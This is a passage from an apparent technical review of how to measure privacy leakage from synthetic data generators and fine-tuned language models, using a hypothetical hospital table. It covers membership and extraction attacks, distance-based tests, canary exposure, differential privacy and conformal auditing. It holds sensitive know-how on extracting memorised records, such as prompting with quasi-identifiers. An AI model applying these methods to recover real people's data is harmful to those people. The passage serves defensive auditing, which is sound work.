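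Another of their results suggests that this conclusion is too strong. In attacks run under the same conditions, without differential privacy, they identified 50% of unusual legal documents and 12% of randomly chosen ones at a 5% false positive rate. Their groups were also small, with 16 to 71 records each, so a single group could not have revealed a correlation weaker than about 0.33. Being unusual seems to identify a high-risk group in some cases, but it seems to be of little use for predicting how the records between the extremes rank by risk.

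*A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025) reports that a panel of 13 experts agreed that custodians should calculate risk for all records, not just a preselected "vulnerable" subset, because the records with the highest risk may lie outside it. This is compatible with the results of Meeus and colleagues, since a method can find riskier rows than random selection does and still miss some of the riskiest. A custodian with limited computing time could use distance or class size to decide which rows to test first, but not to declare the remaining rows safe.

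### An experiment that would answer the question

No published study appears to have compared class size with attack success row by row for a language model fine-tuned on a table. German and colleagues come closest in their data and models, but they scored blocks of 20 rows and removed duplicate tables.

A direct test could use the Adult data with each row as a separate training example. Researchers would fine-tune 200 copies of a small language model, each on a random half of the rows, so that every row was in the training data of about 100 copies. For each row, they would record the log-probability that each copy assigns to it. If these values roughly follow a normal distribution, the method that Knolle and colleagues used gives the row's own AUROC:

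AUROC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ²_in + σ²_out))

μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability, "in" and "out" refer to copies trained with and without the row, and Φ converts the result to a probability using the normal curve. A row with a mean log-probability of −7 in the copies trained on it and −8 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both, would have an AUROC of about 92%.

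With 100 copies in each group, a row that the model had not memorised could score from about 42% to 58% by chance. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026), which scores individual rows for a different kind of model, plots the lower end of each row's confidence interval to account for this. The amount of computation would be manageable. Half of the Adult data is about 1.5 million tokens at 60 tokens per row, so training 200 copies for three passes each would process roughly 900 million tokens.

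The researchers could then check whether rows in small classes have higher scores, and whether class size still helps predict the scores once distance from the nearest neighbours is taken into account. A correlation would not show that class size is the cause, because rows in small classes also tend to contain unusual values. To test the effect of class size separately, the researchers could choose rows that are alone in their class and add one, four or nine invented people with the same quasi-identifiers as each. This would increase the class size to two, five or ten without changing the original row's text. The added people would have the same confidential value as the original person in one version and different values in another.

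The experiment should also record how often each model writes the row's confidential value when the prompt contains only the quasi-identifiers. Tonekaboni and colleagues ran a similar test on health records, prompting their model with an age and a diagnosis or procedure that occurred only once in the training data. If the argument about repetition is right, adding people who share the confidential value will make the model write it more often but make the original person's row harder to detect, so no single score based on class size could predict both outcomes.

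The answer would be useful to custodians only if it held for other models, encoding formats and numbers of training passes. Even then, the attack score could not replace the class size, because a row with an AUROC of 92% may fit one person in the population or forty. *How Should We Measure Empirical Risk when Synthesizing Population Data?* (2026) points out that the usual tests for membership and attribute disclosure do not capture the risk of singling someone out.

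## Can record linkage be run on what the model writes?

A custodian can have a fine-tuned model write as many rows as the training table contains, treat them as a published file, and try to link the training rows to them. Scoring the links is harder than running the comparison because there is no list of true pairs. The result also depends on the rule for comparing rows and on how many rows the model writes.

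Suppose the hospital's model writes the eight rows below. The distance between two rows is the number of categorical columns in which they differ, plus their age difference divided by 48 years, the range of ages in the training table.

| Generated row | Closest training rows | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 34,F,N1,asthma | 1, 3 | 0 |
| 34,F,N1,diabetes | 2 | 0 |
| 36,F,N1,asthma | 1, 3 | 0.04 |
| 51,M,N1,hepatitis | 4, 5 | 0 |
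| 51,M,N1,asthma | 4, 5 | 1 |
| 67,F,N2,diabetes | 7 | 0 |
| 82,M,N2,diabetes | 8 | 1 |
| 79,M,N2,epilepsy | 8 | 0.06 |

### Matching on age, sex and area

*Practical privacy metrics for synthetic data* (Raab, Nowok and Dibben, 2024) applies class sizes to synthetic rows. Its measure of identity disclosure, replicated uniques, is the percentage of training rows whose quasi-identifiers occur exactly once in the training table and exactly once in the synthetic one. Only row 8 qualifies here, so the result is 1/8, or 12.5%. The matching synthetic row has the wrong diagnosis, so an intruder who trusted it would conclude that the 82-year-old man has diabetes.

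DiSCO, short for "disclosive in synthetic, correct in original", measures attribute disclosure. The custodian looks up each training row's quasi-identifiers in the synthetic table and checks whether all the matching rows give the same diagnosis and whether that diagnosis is right. The generated rows for 34-year-old women give different diagnoses, as do those for 51-year-old men. Both 67-year-old women match a single generated row with diabetes, which is right for row 7 and wrong for row 6. Only row 7 counts, so DiSCO is also 12.5%, but it comes from a different patient.

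Raab and colleagues tried both measures on 5,000 people from a Polish survey, using a generator based on decision trees. The combination of sex, age, region and size of town was unique for 48.4% of respondents, and for 14.9% it was also unique in the synthetic data. For 64.9% of respondents, that combination appeared in the synthetic data. For 34.2%, all the matching synthetic rows had the same depression score. That score was correct for 9.5% of all respondents, or about 28% of those whose matching rows agreed.

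Some correct answers reveal nothing personal. For a question about working abroad, the measure counted 2,605 apparent disclosures, but 95% of them were the answer "no", which 89% of all respondents gave. The software flags such cases so that the custodian can exclude them. This works for obvious patterns, but a language model also uses general knowledge from its earlier training, and a custodian could not list all of that in advance.

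### Distance to the closest record

Exact matching misses the generated row "79,M,N2,epilepsy", which differs from row 8 by only three years. Distance to the closest record, shown in the last column of the table, would catch it, and is zero when the generated row is an exact copy.

To judge whether generated rows are too close to the training rows, custodians use holdout rows, which are real rows kept out of training. *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021) proposes taking equal numbers of training and holdout rows and calculating the share of generated rows that are closer to a training row than to any holdout row. A share near 50% suggests that the generator's output is not biased towards the rows it was trained on. *ReMIA* (2026) describes a version that checks whether each training row's nearest neighbour is a generated row or a holdout row,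 again with 50% as the benchmark.

*Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) instead sets a threshold from the distances between real rows. If 5% of real rows have a neighbour within the threshold, we would expect about 50 of 1,000 generated rows to have one too. If 80 do, the measure is 80/50, or 1.6.

*Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment* warns that deleting exact copies of training rows from the output as a precaution can itself reveal membership. If a very large release contained every plausible combination except "82,M,N2,epilepsy", its absence would show that the row was in the training table.

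The result also depends on which columns are compared. *Categorical Prior Lock-in* (2026), a study of generating tables from examples in a prompt, measures distance on numerical columns only. In the hospital table, that would mean comparing only age, so every generated 82-year-old would match row 8 exactly, whatever the sex, area or diagnosis.

### Datasets that pass the test

In many commercial products and research papers, a synthetic dataset passes if the 5th percentile of its distances to the training rows is at least as large as the 5th percentile for holdout rows. In a release of 1,000 rows, the 5th percentile is roughly the 50th-smallest distance, so 49 rows could be exact copies of training rows and the dataset could still pass.

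*The DCR Delusion* compared this test with membership attacks on more than 10,000 synthetic datasets, from nine combinations of data and generator. In seven of the nine, every dataset passed, even when the test also limited exact copies and compared each row's nearest and second-nearest neighbours. For one of those seven, the generator BayNet with Adult census records, the researchers attacked all 1,000 training rows. The attack had an AUROC of at least 80% for 54 rows and at least 60% for 200. They evaluated each row on 1,000 models, so a score of 60% is more than five standard deviations above guessing.

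Failing the test was no more informative than passing it. With BayNet and UK census data, 12% of the datasets failed the stricter version, but the attack worked equally well on those that passed. The average distance didn't help predict attack success either. For two diffusion models, its correlation with attack success ranged from −0.03 to 0.47, but each correlation comes from only ten datasets, so a moderate relationship remains possible.

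Distance can miss a leak, as it did for the person from "Holland-Netherlands" in the Adult data. The attack on that person's row had an AUROC of 94%, yet every generated dataset passed the distance test. Country is only one of fifteen columns, so the generated rows that contained "Holland-Netherlands" were not the closest ones to that person's row.

*Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025), a review, calls distance to the closest record quantitative and easy to interpret. The measure can expose a generator that mostly copies its training data, and it takes far less computing than the attacks in *The DCR Delusion*, which required similar data from elsewhere and 1,000 extra generators for each target. Few intruders would go to that trouble. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026) agrees that such measures are easy to interpret, but calls them poor indicators of the true risk. A custodian can reasonably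 use distance to reject a bad dataset, but not to approve one.

Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026), in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*, report that half of the leading synthetic data vendors rely exclusively on measures of this type. Some vendors also show users the scores, which are computed from the real table, for every dataset generated. If a user adds a guessed row to the dataset and the number of exact matches rises, that row is in the real table.

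### Attacks with a control group

A custodian can get round the missing list of true pairs by checking guesses about people, some of whom were in the training data and some of whom were not. Giomi, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data*, introduced Anonymeter, free software that runs three tests on this principle:

- **Singling out:** the attacker uses the synthetic table to guess a combination of values that exactly one real person has, such as "male, over 80, lives in N2".
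- **Linkability:** the attacker holds two partial records, perhaps age and sex from an employer and area and diagnosis from an insurer, and finds the closest synthetic row to each. If both lead to the same synthetic row, the attacker concludes that they belong to one person.
- **Inference:** the attacker finds the synthetic row closest to what they know about someone and copies the confidential value from it.

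Anonymeter repeats each attack on control records that were not used in training. General patterns in the data help with both groups, so only the difference between them counts as risk:

R = (r_train − r_control) / (1 − r_control)

Here r is the share of guesses that are correct. If an attacker is right about 90% of training patients and 80% of control patients, R is 0.1/0.2, or 0.5, half the improvement a perfect attacker could have achieved. This correction suits language models well because a model's medical knowledge should help the attacker equally with patients inside and outside the training table.

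Giomi and colleagues found that linkability risk with CTGAN was low on all three datasets they tested. They take this as support for the common view that synthetic data break the links between individual records. But on some tables, a low score is compatible with extensive copying. In another experiment, they built files that contained known shares of real training rows, and on the Adult data the reported linkability risk stayed at or below 20% even when a large share of the file was real. They suggest that Adult has too few columns, with too few distinct values, for the attacker to find unambiguous links.

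The linkability test is also narrower than ordinary record linkage. It joins two pieces of information about a person, whereas an intruder with a public register wants to attach a name to a generated row.

### Comparing rows as text

All of these distances compare rows column by column, but a language model outputs text. LevAtt, an attack that Ward and colleagues published in December 2025, therefore writes every row as a string in a consistent format. It scores a candidate row by its smallest Levenshtein distance to any generated row. The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the minimum number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one into the other.

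Suppose a training row contains an income of 48217. A generated value of 98217 is 50,000 away as a number but only one character away as text, while 48199 is 18 away as a number but three characters away as text. If a model has memorised part of a digit sequence, comparing the values as text is more likely to reveal it.

LevAtt needs only the synthetic rows. Ward and colleagues tested it on generators trained on five tables, which describe housing districts, diabetes, proteins, faults in steel plates and shellfish. They trained on 80% of each table, generated as many rows as they had trained on, and scored up to 1,000 training rows and 1,000 others. These are average AUROC scores over three runs:

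| Generator | Housing | Diabetes | Proteins | Steel | Shellfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealTabFormer | 62% | 67% | 70% | 69% | 59% |
| Same method, Qwen 2.5 3B | 59% | 64% | 51% | 54% | 51% |
| Same method, Llama 3.2 3B | 59% | 57% | 50% | 55% | 57% |
| Same method, Mistral 7B | 58% | 52% | 51% | 51% | 50% |
| GReaT | 58% | 50% | 52% | did not converge | 51% |
| TVAE | 51% | 50% | 48% | 50% | 49% |
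| CTGAN | 50% | 48% | 49% | 49% | 50% |

RealTabFormer and GReaT both use GPT-2, a small early language model. TVAE and CTGAN produce whole rows of column values instead of text, and the attack on them did no better than guessing. RealTabFormer was the most exposed, even though its training includes a safeguard based on distance to the closest record. The safeguard compares columns, so it may not stop the model from repeating strings of digits.

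Even with the best of these attacks, most of the rows an intruder flagged would not be training rows. On the protein table, LevAtt identified 35% of RealTabFormer's training rows at a 10% false positive rate. If one in ten candidate rows had been in the training data, about 28% of the flagged rows would be training rows.

The low scores for larger models are not good evidence that size protects privacy, because a model that has learned a table badly has less to leak. RealTabFormer's settings were tuned for GPT-2, and the larger models produced less useful data with them. A classifier trained on RealTabFormer's rows averaged an AUROC of 92% on real data, compared with 64% for one trained on Mistral's.

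Leakage also depended on how many digits a row contained. Ward and colleagues trained RealTabFormer on simulated tables and added ten-digit columns one at a time. LevAtt's success increased as rows grew longer, then levelled off at about 100 digits. A row with several laboratory values and timestamps might therefore be easier to recognise than a row of the hospital table, where each row has only three digits.

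### When the rows are in the prompt

A user can also generate rows without fine-tuning by pasting real rows into a prompt and asking for similar ones. The model can copy directly from the prompt, so results from this method do not measure what a fine-tuned model has memorised, but they provide the clearest comparison between text and column distances.

Ward and colleagues placed 32, 64 or 128 real rows from each of 35 tables in the prompt and repeated each setting three times, for 315 runs per model.

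| Model | Average AUROC | Average of the 20 highest runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 97% |
| TabPFN-v2 | 58% | 97% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54% | 60% |

Picking the highest 20 of 315 runs inflates the average. Each run compared so few rows that, by a rough calculation, a model that leaked nothing would average about 61% by luck. Luck could therefore explain the 60% for GPT-4o-mini, but not the 97%. Leakage was worse with fewer examples in the prompt. For Llama, the average fell from 67% with 32 rows to 60% with 128.

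In some runs, LevAtt perfectly separated the rows in the prompt from other rows, while attacks based on column values did no better than chance. One perfect result came from TabPFN-v2 with 128 rows of baseball statistics. Across the runs, the results of three column-based attacks were almost perfectly correlated with each other but much less correlated with LevAtt's. A text comparison such as LevAtt may therefore add a lot to a column-based attack, while more column distances may add little.

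Ward and colleagues attribute the leak to language models writing numbers digit by digit. This cannot be the whole explanation, because TabPFN-v2, a model built for tables, received its input as numbers rather than text. A simpler possibility is that a generated row repeats several cells exactly but differs greatly in others. The large differences would dominate a column distance, while the exact repetitions would keep the text distance small.

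Comparing rows as text can also mislead. If a model writes 17.5 as 17.500, the numbers are equal but the strings are two characters apart, so the custodian should standardise the format first. The number of edits also depends on word length, so it can misrepresent how closely a row matches a person. Two edits turn row 8 into "82,F,N1,epilepsy", which describes a woman in another area. Changing only the diagnosis, to "diabetes", takes more edits, but the quasi-identifiers still match the same man.

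A sensible custodian would use at least one comparison of each kind and report all the results. A custodian who reports only the highest score needs to check that score on fresh rows, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

### How many rows does the intruder see?

An agency publishes a fixed number of rows, but a language model can keep generating them, which gives a memorised row more chances to appear. Ward and colleagues had RealTabFormer generate between a quarter and ten times as many rows as it was trained on, and LevAtt's AUROC rose with every increase. On one dataset it gained up to 20 percentage points between one and ten times the training size. A larger file gives every real row closer neighbours, but that alone doesn't explain the increase, because the AUROC compares training rows with other real rows.

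Some measures change misleadingly with sample size. If a tenfold sample contains "82,M,N2" ten times, the man in row 8 no longer counts as a replicated unique, although the intruder now has ten generated diagnoses to compare instead of one. For releases smaller than the training table, Raab and colleagues found that DiSCO falls as it should, because fewer people have a match. But the share of definite answers that are correct hardly changes, so the people who do have a match are no safer.

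Ganev and De Cristofaro argue that custodians should evaluate the model rather than one dataset drawn from it. Early synthetic-data products generated a single file and discarded the model, but newer ones let customers draw unlimited rows and specify some of the values. Anonymeter's tests assume the older arrangement, in which an intruder has one file and cannot query the model.

A linkage rate for a model therefore needs a sampling budget, the number of rows or answers that the intruder can obtain. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, build such a budget into the definition of extraction. If the model produces a particular text with probability q in one attempt, the chance that it does so at least once in n independent attempts is

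p = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

In one example, Pythia 12B produced a 50-token passage with probability 16.2% when prompted with the preceding text. The usual test, which always takes the most probable next token, missed the passage because the correct token ranked second at one position. An intruder who randomly sampled from the model instead would have a 65% chance of obtaining the passage within six attempts and 90% within 14.

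Hayes and colleagues measured the difference on 10,000 emails from the training data of a smaller model, Pythia 2.8B. The usual test extracted 1.3% of them, while random sampling with unlimited attempts could reach 9.04%. The usual test overstates the risk when the intruder has only a few attempts. If an email counts as extracted only when it has at least a 50% chance of appearing, the rate does not reach 1.3% until the intruder has made more than 17 attempts. The choice of measure can also change which model looks safer. Pythia 1B leaked more than GPT-Neo 1.3B under the usual test, but less under the new measure, regardless of the number of attempts.

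Later work that uses the definition includes *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a toolkit for privacy audits, and *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). Hayes and colleagues don't recommend specific values of n and p, because the acceptable risk depends on how sensitive the text is. They suggest basing n on how many queries an intruder has the resources to make, or enforcing it by limiting queries. A hospital could limit queries if it offered the model as a service, but not after publishing the weights. Even with a limit, several users might pool their queries.

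### Starting from what the intruder knows

The budget also has to specify the prompt. Suppose the hospital's model starts a row with "82,M,N2" once in 2,000 rows, and then continues with "epilepsy" one time in ten. If an intruder lets the model write freely, each row it generates has a 1 in 20,000 chance of reproducing row 8. An intruder who already knows the man's age, sex and area can put them in the prompt, which raises the chance to 1 in 10.

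| | q | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes whole rows | 1/20,000 | about 13,900 | about 46,100 |
| The prompt is "82,M,N2," | 1/10 | 7 | 22 |

With 100 attempts on the same model, the chance of obtaining the row is about 0.5% in one case and almost 100% in the other. A custodian who tests only rows the model writes freely could badly underestimate what a neighbour can learn.

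Ordinary linkage is useless for the prompted rows, however. Every answer to "82,M,N2," matches the man on age, sex and area because the intruder typed those values. Only the diagnosis comes from the model, and in this example nine answers in ten get it wrong. Hayes and colleagues point out that an intruder can check some secrets independently, such as a credit card number. A neighbour can't check a diagnosis that way, and with enough attempts the model will name every common illness.

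Comparing against a control group, as Anonymeter does, gives a better measure for this case. The custodian prompts the model with the quasi-identifiers of training patients and of similar patients outside the table, and counts how often the model's most frequent answer is right. If it is right for 40% of the training patients and 25% of the others, R is 0.15/0.75, or 0.2.

Control records matter more for short answers than for long ones, because many models would guess a one-word diagnosis correctly, but hardly any would write 50 unseen tokens correctly by luck. Hayes and colleagues checked their method on emails that Pythia had not seen. Only 0.3% of these emails had at least a 90% chance of being extracted within 500,000 attempts, compared with 4.4% of the training emails.

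### When nothing links

If the hospital samples 10,000 rows and row 8 never appears, it can rule out only values of q above about 3/10,000, with 95% confidence. If the true value is 1/20,000, as in the example, the hospital had a 61% chance of not seeing row 8, but an intruder who draws 46,100 rows will probably obtain it.

Giomi and colleagues describe attack results as lower bounds on the risk, because a better attack might succeed where theirs failed. So Anonymeter discards any test in which the attacker does no better than random guessing, instead of reporting a risk of zero. For CTGAN on the Adult data, it discarded 32% of the linkability tests.

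A custodian can also remove links from the output without making the model any safer. Ward and colleagues propose a defence that makes less probable digits more likely as the model writes. They increased its strength until LevAtt's AUROC fell from as high as 79% to 55%, with little loss of data quality. They acknowledge that other attacks might still succeed. The defence changes how the software picks tokens but not the weights, so an intruder who has the weights can turn it off.

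## Can the model's own probabilities stand in for an equivalence class?

A custodian who can read a model's probabilities can enter "82,M,N2," and compare the probabilities of all the diagnoses that could come next, without waiting for row 8 to appear in a sample. If only two or three are at all likely, an intruder has a short list of possible diagnoses, much as a small equivalence class is a short list of rows. Counting the likely diagnoses is the most promising way to apply class size to a language model, but the count needs several corrections.

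### Turning a rank into bits

The usual measure is called exposure, which is a technical term in this setting. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Sharer*, added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to a collection of financial news and trained a small language model on it. When they typed the sentence with the first few digits of the number, the model supplied the rest. To measure how well a model has learned such a secret, they list every value it could have had, sort the list by the model's probabilities, and find the rank of the true value:

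exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true value)

Suppose there are 16 possible diagnoses and the model ranks the correct one, epilepsy, second after the prompt "82,M,N2,". The exposure is log₂ 16 − log₂ 2 = 3 bits. An intruder who guessed in the model's order would reach the correct diagnosis on the second try, compared with an average of 8.5 tries in a random order.

A high exposure can also occur by chance. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (Jagielski, 2023) calculates that if secrets were ranked at random, half would have an exposure of at least 1 bit and a quarter at least 2. By the same reasoning, one in eight would reach 3 bits, so a hospital with eight patients should expect one such result even from a model that has memorised nothing. With more patients, the custodian can check whether the median is above 1 bit.

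The highest possible exposure grows with the number of candidates, from 1 bit for a yes-or-no column to 4 bits for 16 diagnoses and about 30 bits for a nine-digit number. *The Secret Sharer* defends this property by arguing that revealing one secret out of a vast number does more damage than revealing one of a few dozen. But it means a custodian cannot compare exposures between columns with different numbers of possible values.

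A high rank also does not guarantee that the model will write the value. In another experiment by Carlini and colleagues, the inserted number 281265017 ranked first among a billion candidates, but the most probable first digit was 0. Always choosing the most probable next digit would therefore have missed the number.

### Why a rank of two is not a class of two

In a class of two rows, an intruder with no other knowledge has a 1/2 chance of picking the right one. The first two candidates in a model's ranking can have very different probabilities, as in these invented figures for two models:

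| Diagnosis | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Epilepsy (true) | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| The other 14 together | 0.05 | 0.55 |

Epilepsy has an exposure of 3 bits under both models. An intruder who trusts model A will be almost certain, wrongly, that the man has asthma. An intruder who trusts model B will think epilepsy nearly as likely as asthma, but neither very likely. One could instead count the diagnoses needed to cover 95% of the probability, which is two for model A and many more for model B. But that count is reliable only if the probabilities are, and model A is badly overconfident about this patient.

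The other difficulty is that a model may rank a value highly because it is common. If the man had high blood pressure, a model with ordinary medical knowledge might rank that diagnosis first and give him the maximum exposure of 4 bits, even if his row had never been in the table. Carlini and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their secrets at random. Nothing in financial news makes one social security number more likely than another, so a high rank for the inserted number is good evidence that the model memorised it.

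In *Secrets Everywhere*, Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026) met the same difficulty in models that predict where people will go next. Such a model has to learn the same places that people may want to keep private. The researchers therefore compared each three-day record of a person's movements with at least 100 similar records that the model had not seen. If training records ranked no higher than unseen ones, about 10% of them would land in the top tenth of their comparison groups. In three collections of phone and location data, the shares were 22%, 67% and 89%.

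These shares may overstate memorisation. Kouam and colleagues trained on the most central record of each group, which could rank highly just because it was typical. Their comparison groups exclude absurd alternatives (a hospital's would leave out ovarian cancer for an 82-year-old man), but common values still have an advantage over rare ones.

### Comparing models with and without the row

A better remedy is to measure how the ranking changes when the row is absent from training. The simplest comparison is with the public model, before any fine-tuning. Capano and Böhler (2026), in *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning*, used this comparison to test a model built for tables, which predicts a missing value from example rows that the user supplies. To prevent the model from working out the answer from the examples, they supplied copies of the row in question, one for each possible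 answer. They repeated the test in 48 variations, averaged the results, and subtracted the public model's average.

They found only moderate signs of memorisation, even with training designed to cause it. The signs appeared in eight of ten tasks, with an AUROC of up to 67%, and mostly disappeared under realistic training. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the public one also revealed false alarms, in which the public model separated training records from other records just as well.

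The public model has not seen any of the hospital's patients, however, so this comparison mixes what the model learned from row 8 with what it learned from everyone else. Fine-tuning a second copy without row 8, as in the EDPB's test, separates the two. These invented figures continue the example of model B:

| Model | Probability of epilepsy after "82,M,N2," | Rank among 16 | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
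| Public model | 0.03 | 8 | 1 bit |
| Fine-tuned on the other seven patients | 0.08 | 4 | 2 bits |
| Fine-tuned on all eight patients | 0.20 | 2 | 3 bits |

Fine-tuning adds two bits. One comes from the other patients and would be there even if the man had never visited the hospital. An exposure measure should count only the other bit, which comes from his own row. Each figure should be an average over several training runs.

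A hospital that cannot do those runs could instead add invented patients with random diagnoses and measure their exposure. Researchers call such planted records canaries. The results depend heavily on how the hospital plants them, as Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues found at OpenAI (*Unmasking the Secret Code*, 2026). They fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter model to sort bank customers' questions, and added 64 invented customers with random four-digit codes. For invented customers who appeared four times, the median exposure was 3.4 bits when all the others also appeared four times, and the maximum of 13.3 bits when some of the others appeared more often.

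Exposure also depended on when customers appeared in training. With a constant learning rate, customers who appeared eight times had a median exposure of 3.7 bits if they appeared early and 13.3 bits if they appeared late. When the learning rate fell during training, the median was 8.8 bits for early customers and 1.3 bits for late ones. Invented patients can show that a model memorises, but their exposure is not a good estimate of any real patient's.

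### A limit on how much one row can matter

Differential privacy turns the comparison between training with and without a row into a guarantee. A developer usually achieves it by capping the influence of each training example on every update to the weights, then adding random noise. Let S and S′ be two tables that differ by one row, and let E be any set of possible results, such as all the cases in which the model answers "epilepsy". Training is differentially private if

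Pr(result in E after training on S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result in E after training on S′) + δ

for every such pair of tables and every E. Here δ is a tiny allowance for failure. If it is zero, the model can change an intruder's odds that the row was in the table by at most a factor of e^ε. With ε = 1, even odds can rise to at most 2.7 to 1, a probability of 73%.

The guarantee also applies to the model's answers. If a model trained without row 8 answers "epilepsy" with probability 0.08, then with ε = 0.5 a model trained with the row gives that answer with probability at most 0.08 × 1.65, or 0.13. Both probabilities are averaged over the randomness of training. The rise to 0.20 in the example would require an ε of at least 0.92.

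Class size offers nothing comparable for a unique row, since its ceiling is 1 however little the model learned. Differential privacy can still limit the risk to that patient. Its limit holds for every prompt, format and number of queries, even if the intruder knows all the other rows. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, prove that one formula covers attempts to single out a record, guess a confidential value or reconstruct a whole row. With δ at zero and only ε known, their limit on the attacker's chance of success is the smaller of

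e^ε × b and 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − b)

where b is the chance of success without the model. If all 16 diagnoses were equally likely beforehand, b would be 1/16, and with ε = 1 the limit would be 17%.

A common objection is that ε is hard to interpret. Developers of large neural networks often accept values up to about 10, for which this formula allows near-certain success. Kulynych and colleagues answer that ε alone leaves out information about how the noise works, and that the full relation between an attack's true and false positive rates gives a much lower limit on its success. For the state-level data of the 2020 US census, where ε was 10.6, a standard analysis allows an attack's success rate to rise by more than 99 percentage points in the worst case, while theirs allows a rise of 52. For an attacker trying to infer a disease that affects one person in 10,000, they put the limit below 0.001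 percentage points.

The choice of b therefore matters a great deal, and Kulynych and colleagues warn that an organisation could understate its risk by assuming an attacker who knows too little. A hospital should at least report the worst case over all values of b.

The other objection is that adding noise lowers accuracy. Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, with enough noise to limit the worst-case rise in attack success to 15 percentage points. With the noise that an older analysis required, the model was right 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Their analysis allowed less noise for the same limit and raised accuracy to 70%, a large gain but still a poor result for a task with two possible answers.

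The guarantee also depends on which unit the developer chooses to protect. If the unit is one row and a patient has ten rows, the limit on the odds for that patient uses 10ε. Differential privacy does not hide what many patients have in common, so a model could satisfy it and still correctly output that older men in N2 often have epilepsy. It also does not measure how many people a row could describe.

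Exposure can serve as a check on a claimed ε. Jagielski shows that, for randomly chosen secrets that each appear once in training,

ε ≥ ln 2 × (median exposure − 1)

apart from sampling error. A median of 3 bits implies an ε of at least 1.4, so a developer who had promised ε = 1 would have made a mistake somewhere. A low median would not confirm the promise, because a better test might reveal more.

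### A short list with a known error rate

To count candidates, a custodian still needs to decide where the model's ranking stops being informative. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (Huang, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to do this for released documents, such as redacted court cases. The attacker compares a document with a list of candidate people and gives each person a score, and the scores for a document add up to 1. The method turns these scores into a set of candidates that contains the right person with a chosen confidence, for example 95%.

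The auditor begins with documents whose subjects are known. For each document, the auditor goes down the attacker's ranking and adds up the scores until the total includes the right person's score. A low total means the attacker found the person quickly. With 100 such documents and 95% confidence, the auditor takes the 96th smallest total as the cut-off.

For a new document, the set contains every candidate whose running total is no higher than the cut-off. If the scores are 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1, the running totals are 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1. With a cut-off of 0.92, the first three candidates are in the set.

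This works because, if the new document comes from the same source as the old ones, its total is equally likely to fall at any position among theirs, so it falls at or below the 96th smallest at least 95% of the time. The attacker's scores do not have to be accurate probabilities. If they are overconfident, the right person will often be far down the ranking in the known documents, which raises the cut-off. The method also works when a service returns only text, because the auditor can ask the same question repeatedly and use how often each answer appears as its score.

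These are some of Huang and colleagues' results at 95% confidence. The attacker ranks candidates by how closely their profiles match the document's wording.

| Documents and attacker's knowledge | Candidates | Attacker's first choice is right | Median set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court cases, basic case details | 1,268 | 5.2% | 1,268 |
| Court cases, keywords | 1,268 | 97.3% | 1 |
| Court cases in the quasi-identifier version, keywords | 1,268 | 87.2% | 4 |
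| Short biographies, profile information | 1,000 | 36.2% | 264 |
| Descriptions of fictional people, original descriptions | about 400 | 50.0% | 169.5 |

For the same court cases, an attacker is left with every candidate or only one, depending on what the attacker already knows. The number of candidates also depends on the chosen confidence. When Huang and colleagues raised it from 95% to 99%, the median set for the cases in the quasi-identifier version grew from 4 candidates to 19.

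The last two rows of the table show that a large set does not protect a person as a large k-anonymity class would, although Huang and colleagues compare the two. A class of 170 limits the chance of picking the right row to 0.6%. For the fictional people, the median set had about 170 candidates, yet the attacker's first choice was right half the time. To include the right person in 95% of cases, the method must allow for the hardest documents, which can make the sets large even when the attacker's best guess is good. Huang and colleagues warn that one divided by the set size is not a probability of re-identification, but the release rule they suggest, based on a minimum set size, could still pass documents that an attacker would identify at the first attempt. An auditor should report how often the first choice is right alongside the set size.

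The 95% guarantee holds only if the right person is on the list of candidates and the attacker stays the same. When Huang and colleagues kept only the 50 best matches for each fictional description, the right person was missing from the list 16% of the time, and the sets contained that person in only 84% of cases. In a test on blogs, they set the cut-off with an attacker who had ten known posts by each author, then applied it to one who had a single post. The share of sets with the right author fell to 83.5%. The 95% is also an average over documents, so the sets could miss unusual people much more often.

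### From released documents to fine-tuned rows

Huang and colleagues' attacker reads a document about the person. A fine-tuned model has no such document, so the hospital would prompt it with the quasi-identifiers and use the possible diagnoses as the candidates. Each candidate's score would be the probability the model gives it, rescaled so that the scores add up to 1.

The hospital would need far more than eight patients. With 2,000, it could set the cut-off on a random half of the patients in the training table and build sets for the other half. It should not set the cut-off on patients outside the table, because the model may rank their diagnoses differently. It should put all of a patient's rows in the same half and sample one row per patient.

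It should then repeat the procedure, with a new cut-off, on similar patients who were not in the table. If the median set has three diagnoses for training patients and five for the others, the reduction from five to three is evidence of memorisation, while the reduction from 16 to five comes from general patterns. Changing the prompt, the format or the number of training passes would require a new cut-off.

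The candidates could also be people. An intruder who suspects that some patient has epilepsy could write a row for each person in a population register, giving their age, sex and area followed by "epilepsy", and rank the people by the probability the model gives that row. But the forty 82-year-old men in N2, who form an equivalence class, would all produce the same row and get the same probability. No prompt built only from these values can separate them, so the set must contain all forty or none.

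### One row, several formats

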